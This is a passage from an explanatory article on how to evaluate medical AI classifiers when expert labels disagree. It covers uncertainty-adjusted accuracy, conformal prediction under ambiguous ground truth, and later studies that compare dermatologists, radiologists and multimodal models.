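The preprint's abstract states that evaluation with IRN "severely over-estimates performance". An overestimate is normally a measurement above the true value, which here would be the share of patients whose actual condition is among the classifier's guesses. The study has no biopsies or follow-up visits to establish that share, and instead compares two ways of using the same opinions.

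The fixed label would give a higher score even if nobody knew anything about the true diagnoses. Suppose 100 cases each have two candidate conditions, and the panel's favourite ranks first in 60% of the draws. A classifier picks the favourite in 70 cases and the runner-up in 30. Its top-1 accuracy against the fixed label is 70%, but its adjusted accuracy is

$$0.70 \times 0.6 + 0.30 \times 0.4 = 0.54.$$

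A poor classifier that picked the favourite in only 30 cases would rise from 30% to 46%. Averaging over the draws pulls both scores towards the middle, so a classifier that usually agrees with the fixed label will tend to lose points. Classifiers trained and selected on IRN are likely to agree with that label often. Some of the reported gap may therefore come from how the researchers built the classifiers. They could have tested this by training another set on Plackett–Luce plausibilities.

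Whether 70% or 54% is closer to the classifier's real accuracy depends on how often the panel's favourite diagnosis is correct. Suppose it is correct equally often whichever condition the classifier picks. If it is correct in 90% of cases, the real accuracy is 66%, and the fixed label gives the better estimate. If it is correct in only 60% of cases, the real accuracy is 54%, the same as the adjusted score. The fixed-label score is too high in both cases, which supports the claim that fixed labels overstate accuracy, but not any particular size for the error.

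Both scores could be too high or too low, because a classifier's errors are probably related to the panel's. A classifier that learned from dermatologists may have learned their mistakes, in which case its real accuracy could be lower than either score. It could also be higher than both if the classifier picked up visual signs that the panel missed.

The size of the gap also depends on the chosen reliability. The revised paper's conclusion that performance in real use "may be much lower" is therefore a reasonable warning, but the results don't establish it. They better support the narrower claim that a classifier's score against one panel's labels would probably fall if a new panel labelled the same cases.

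### What others can recheck

The researchers could not publish the photographs because of data-sharing agreements, but readers can check much of the analysis using Google DeepMind's repository. It covers 1,947 cases, eight more than the test set described in the paper, and its documentation does not explain the difference. A separate file gives the risk level of each condition. Anyone may reuse the annotations and predictions with attribution. The company archived the repository in March 2025 and no longer updates it.

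A notebook in the repository recreates the figures for PrIRN. To repeat the Plackett–Luce results, users must rerun the sampler on the whole dataset for each reliability setting. Other researchers could use these files to supply the exact accuracies missing from the paper, check how the code treats ties and calculate high-risk accuracy with a group that changes between draws. They could also test the narrower claim directly by inferring plausibilities from some of the dermatologists and checking how well the adjusted score predicts a classifier's agreement with the others.

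The files omit the photographs, so nobody outside the project can run a new image classifier on these cases or judge whether a picture was too blurred to support a diagnosis. They also omit the patients' details, so outsiders can't check whether the labels are less certain for some skin types or age groups.

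## Later tests and uses of the idea, in medicine and beyond

If a classifier always lists three conditions, a doctor cannot tell whether three are enough. *Conformal prediction* produces longer lists when the classifier is less certain, and the lists contain the right answer at a rate chosen in advance. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, a companion to the dermatology study, Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) showed that the lists fall short of this rate when the labels come from a vote among experts who disagree.

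### Lists that should contain the right answer

The technique needs some labelled cases that the classifier has not trained on, called calibration cases. For each one, the testers record the probability that the classifier gave to the reference label. They then choose a threshold $\tau$ that the desired share of these probabilities, say 73%, will reach. For a new patient with images $x$, the system lists every condition whose probability $\pi_k(x)$ is at least as high:

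$$C(x) = \{k : \pi_k(x) \ge \tau\}.$$

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 73%, $\tau$ is the 27th-smallest recorded probability. If the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, the list will contain the reference label with at least 73% probability. This holds even for a poor classifier, which will produce longer lists.

However, the guarantee covers only the reference label. For the lesion that six dermatologists annotated, a list containing only hemangioma would count as a success, although hemangioma has just 0.33 of the plausibility under IRN. To measure the effect on the dermatology data, Stutz and colleagues calibrated on the voted labels with a target of 73%, close to their classifier's top-3 accuracy. The resulting lists covered only 62% of the plausibility on average. One list omitted melanoma, which the annotators had included.

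They fix this by drawing ten labels for each calibration case, in proportion to the plausibilities, and setting the threshold using all the draws. Coverage then reached 73%, but the average list grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

Drawing labels in this way avoids a weakness of uncertainty-adjusted accuracy, which at very high reliability does not penalize a classifier for omitting melanoma from its predictions for the lesion assessed by six dermatologists. In the conformal method, melanoma would still be the label in about 27% of the draws. But the experiment used the IRN shares as fixed plausibilities, so it accounts for disagreement among the dermatologists but not for the chance that another panel would divide differently.

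The dermatology experiment measures coverage only against dermatologists' opinions. In a separate test on artificial data with three overlapping classes, the researchers knew the true classes. Lists calibrated on voted labels fell well short of the 95% coverage target for those classes, while lists calibrated on drawn labels met it. This supports the claim that voted labels hide real errors, but the conditions were ideal because the researchers drew the labels from the true probabilities, which real dermatologists may get wrong.

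### Stronger guarantees and richer outputs

Using several labels per case weakens the mathematical guarantee. The usual proof relies on the new patient and the calibration cases being interchangeable, but each calibration case now appears ten times. If $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of misses, Stutz and colleagues could prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$ for this method, instead of $1-\alpha$. For a 73% target, the guarantee is 46%, though the measured coverage was about 73%. They also offer a variant that comes close to the full guarantee by setting aside some calibration cases for a correction.

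*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) recovered the full guarantee with a different statistic, the *e-value*. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 when the new case resembles the calibration cases, so its probability of reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the full guarantee still holds when testers draw several labels. The original method averages p-values, which doubles the bound on the probability of error.

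Gauthier and colleagues tested this on 857 ambiguous photographs from CIFAR-10. With a 70% target, the e-value lists included the label about 90% of the time, while the original method's lists were shorter and included it close to 70% of the time. A tester can also get a proven 70% from the original method by setting its target to 85%. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the original method seems to give better predictions in practice, so their result matters mainly to someone who needs a formal guarantee.

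In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) changed the system's output. For each patient, it produces a *credal region*, a range of probability distributions that should contain the panel's plausibilities at a chosen rate. For example, the region might allow a probability of 50% to 70% for low risk. A wide region means there is a lot of uncertainty about the probabilities. If every distribution in the region is spread over several classes, the case itself is ambiguous. Caprio and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether total uncertainty divides neatly into these two parts.

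They tried the method on 1,947 dermatology cases, using the three risk levels as classes. The lists they derived from the regions were mostly shorter than those from an earlier method, but on average they still contained nearly all three levels, so a doctor would learn very little from them. The published algorithm also checks every possible subset of the classes, which is feasible for three classes (eight subsets) but not for 419 conditions.

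### Confidence and agreement in the 2026 studies

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) comes close to testing the dermatology study's claim, but it examines a classifier's confidence rather than its accuracy. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%. Suppose expert opinion on each of 100 lesions splits 60% to 40% between mole and melanoma. A majority vote labels all of them moles, so a classifier that is completely certain of "mole" looks perfectly calibrated, even though it would agree with a randomly chosen dermatologist only 60% of the time.

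Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. The paper shows, under simplifying assumptions, that fitting this number to voted labels leaves the classifier too confident, and that the error grows as annotators disagree more. One of its remedies needs only one annotation per case, and on all the benchmarks it worked as well as using the full distribution of opinions. This can work because the disagreement still shows up across the whole set of cases. If the testers took one dermatologist's answer for each of the 100 lesions, about 40 of the answers would be melanoma.

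*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* cites the dermatology study and shares its premise, but examines how uncertain labels affect experts' scores. Five radiologists recorded whether each of nine findings was present on 500 chest X-rays, and the majority answer became the label. Three other radiologists and several general-purpose AI models then gave their own answers. The authors reason that if three of the five chose the majority answer, another radiologist should choose it with a probability of about 0.6. The results fit this well, as the three radiologists' average accuracy was 0.63 where the panel had split three to two and 0.95 where it was unanimous.

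The accuracy figures for one of the nine findings, support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, show how uncertain labels can hide a weak model:

| Panel's agreement | X-rays | Radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3 looks nearly as good as the radiologists on the disputed X-rays, but it trails them by 26 percentage points where the panel was unanimous. The authors therefore recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement. This is simpler than modelling expert opinion, but it would be hard to apply to the dermatology data, where many cases have few annotators and each annotator can list several conditions.

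The authors also argue that every metric has this problem, including those that use the full spread of opinions, which would cover adjusted accuracy. Their argument is strongest for yes-or-no questions, where a guesser is right half the time. Someone guessing among 419 skin conditions would almost never be right, so adjusted accuracy could easily distinguish an expert from a guesser, though it might still fail to distinguish between two good classifiers.

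Stutz and colleagues warn that scores against uncertain labels are too high, while *The Illusion of AI Expertise* shows that such scores can be misleadingly low. Both can happen on the same test. When the label is fixed, a classifier that has learned to predict the panel's favourite answer scores too high, and an expert who reasonably prefers the runner-up scores too low.

Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, avoid comparing AI with a single panel's label in isolation. They used 78 cases that three dermatologists had each diagnosed from patients' own photographs. They held out one dermatologist at a time and compared that person's answers, and those of three AI models, with the answers of the other two. Like the discrepancy ratio, this measures AI against the level of agreement that experts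 reach among themselves. With photographs only, the results were:

| What had to match | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis is on at least one colleague's list | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice is on at least one colleague's list | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis is on both colleagues' lists | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
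| First choice is the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

A certified dermatologist would thus score only 29% on a test that used two colleagues' combined first choice as the label. The cases were harder than average, but the figure shows how much a label can depend on who is on the panel. The result does not show whether adjusted scores are more accurate, because the authors did not calculate any.

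With 78 cases, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, which is too large to tell whether Gemini, the best model, matches a dermatologist or trails slightly. Some of Claude's diagnoses did not match any category in the dataset and were counted as wrong, which the authors estimate lowered its score by about five points on the strictest measure. They chose cheaper models and regard the results as a lower bound on what AI can do.

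The models' confidence ratings did little to identify difficult cases. On a larger set of 318 cases, their average confidence in their first choice was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5, and it barely varied with the dermatologists' confidence. A clinic could not rely on these ratings to decide which patients a doctor should see.

### Everyday photographs and Wikipedia comments

The preprint of the dermatology study also includes examples from outside medicine, such as CIFAR-10, where 178 test images have an annotation certainty below 99%. Gauthier and colleagues counted 857 ambiguous images in the same test set because they included any image for which at least two labels each received 10% or more of the votes. If 40 people call a photograph a cat and 10 call it a dog, the photograph is ambiguous by that rule, but its annotation certainty is high because "cat" has a clear lead.

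The second example is a set of Wikipedia comments that annotators rated for toxicity. About half of the comments rated toxic have uncertain labels. A moderation filter is supposed to catch toxic comments, so its measured success may depend heavily on who rated them.

The method fits toxicity labels less well. Stutz and colleagues explicitly leave out doubt about what the classes mean, and people often disagree about toxicity because they differ on what counts as toxic. More annotators would give a better estimate of how opinion is divided, but no later test could show who was right, the way a biopsy sometimes can for a skin lesion.

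### The case for better reference answers

Many researchers would prefer to improve the labels instead of modelling the doubt about them. Testers could use biopsies, follow patients over time, or use adjudication, in which experts discuss each disputed case until they agree. The best argument for improving the labels is that experts can all make the same mistake, which no analysis of their opinions will reveal.

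In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) found many such cases among images taken with a dermatoscope, a device that magnifies and lights the skin. They trained neural networks of five designs and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. Chance would have produced about three at most if errors had fallen on images at random. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 controls that every network had classified correctly.

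The dermatologists' answers matched the reference labels 66.2% of the time on the controls and 29.6% on the difficult images. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, fell from 0.61 to 0.08. Agreement among the dermatologists fell less, from 0.46 to 0.28 on a related scale.

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because they would make both the networks and the doctors appear to fail. But among the difficult images, biopsies had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels whose source the researchers could trace. The researchers also name poor image quality as a primary cause, but the evidence is weaker. Blur or low quality gave the dermatologists trouble with only 18 of the 270 images, so most of the difficult images must be hard for other reasons.

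These results support the idea of inherent uncertainty, since people and machines struggled with the same images. They also show a limit of using expert opinion as the reference. The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 58 of the melanomas among the difficult images, and in 18 of those cases the majority diagnosed a mole. A test that used the majority diagnosis as its label would have recorded those 18 cancers as moles and marked any classifier that made the same mistake as correct. Drawing plausibilities from the dermatologists' opinions would have helped only where some dermatologists disagreed with the majority.

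But better references are often unavailable. Doctors usually biopsy lesions that already look suspicious, so a test set of only biopsied cases would leave out many of the patients a general skin-diagnosis system is meant to serve. Pathologists also disagree, particularly about lesions on the border between a mole and a melanoma. Follow-up takes time, and a rash that clears up may never get a firm diagnosis.

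Adjudication is easier to arrange, and it can correct an annotator's slip or a misread instruction. But the experts still have only the same photograph, and Stutz and colleagues argue that even costly adjudication generally cannot resolve inherent uncertainty. *The Illusion of AI Expertise* makes the related point that when two doctors disagree and a third decides, the third doctor's answer is one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other label.

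Testers could combine the two approaches, using biopsy results where they exist and plausibilities for the remaining cases. They could also use the biopsied cases to check the statistical model. If the plausibilities are sound, about 30% of the lesions given a 30% plausibility of melanoma should turn out to be melanoma.

### What evaluators would do differently

Stutz and colleagues accept that a single label, treated as certain, may be good enough for many uses of AI. Their advice is for medical diagnosis, but it applies equally to other high-stakes tests that use expert labels.

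Their method needs each expert's original answer, so whoever builds a test set should keep the individual annotations and record which expert gave each one. Dolphin and Knowles used a dataset whose public version merges the three dermatologists' diagnoses into one list. They had to work out from the confidence ratings where one doctor's answers ended and the next doctor's began, and this gave a usable result for only 78 of 318 cases.

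Evaluators should also state how they combined the opinions, which Stutz and colleagues say often goes unreported. Evaluators who have no good basis for choosing a reliability value should report scores over a range of values. For a single product, this shows how much the measured accuracy depends on trust in the annotators.

A buyer choosing between two products should compare them at every reliability setting in the range, using the same draws for both. Suppose product A scores 78% at the highest reliability and 70% at the lowest, while product B scores 76% and 72%. A test with fixed labels would probably favour A, but B is ahead if the annotators are less reliable. If one product leads throughout the range, the buyer can be more confident that its lead does not depend on how reliable the annotators are assumed to be.

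Most of this requires only computing time, because testers can score stored predictions against new draws without running the classifier again. A test set with one opinion per case contains no record of disagreement, so its owners would have to pay for more annotations. They could start with the high-risk cases, which had fewer annotators on average in the dermatology data.
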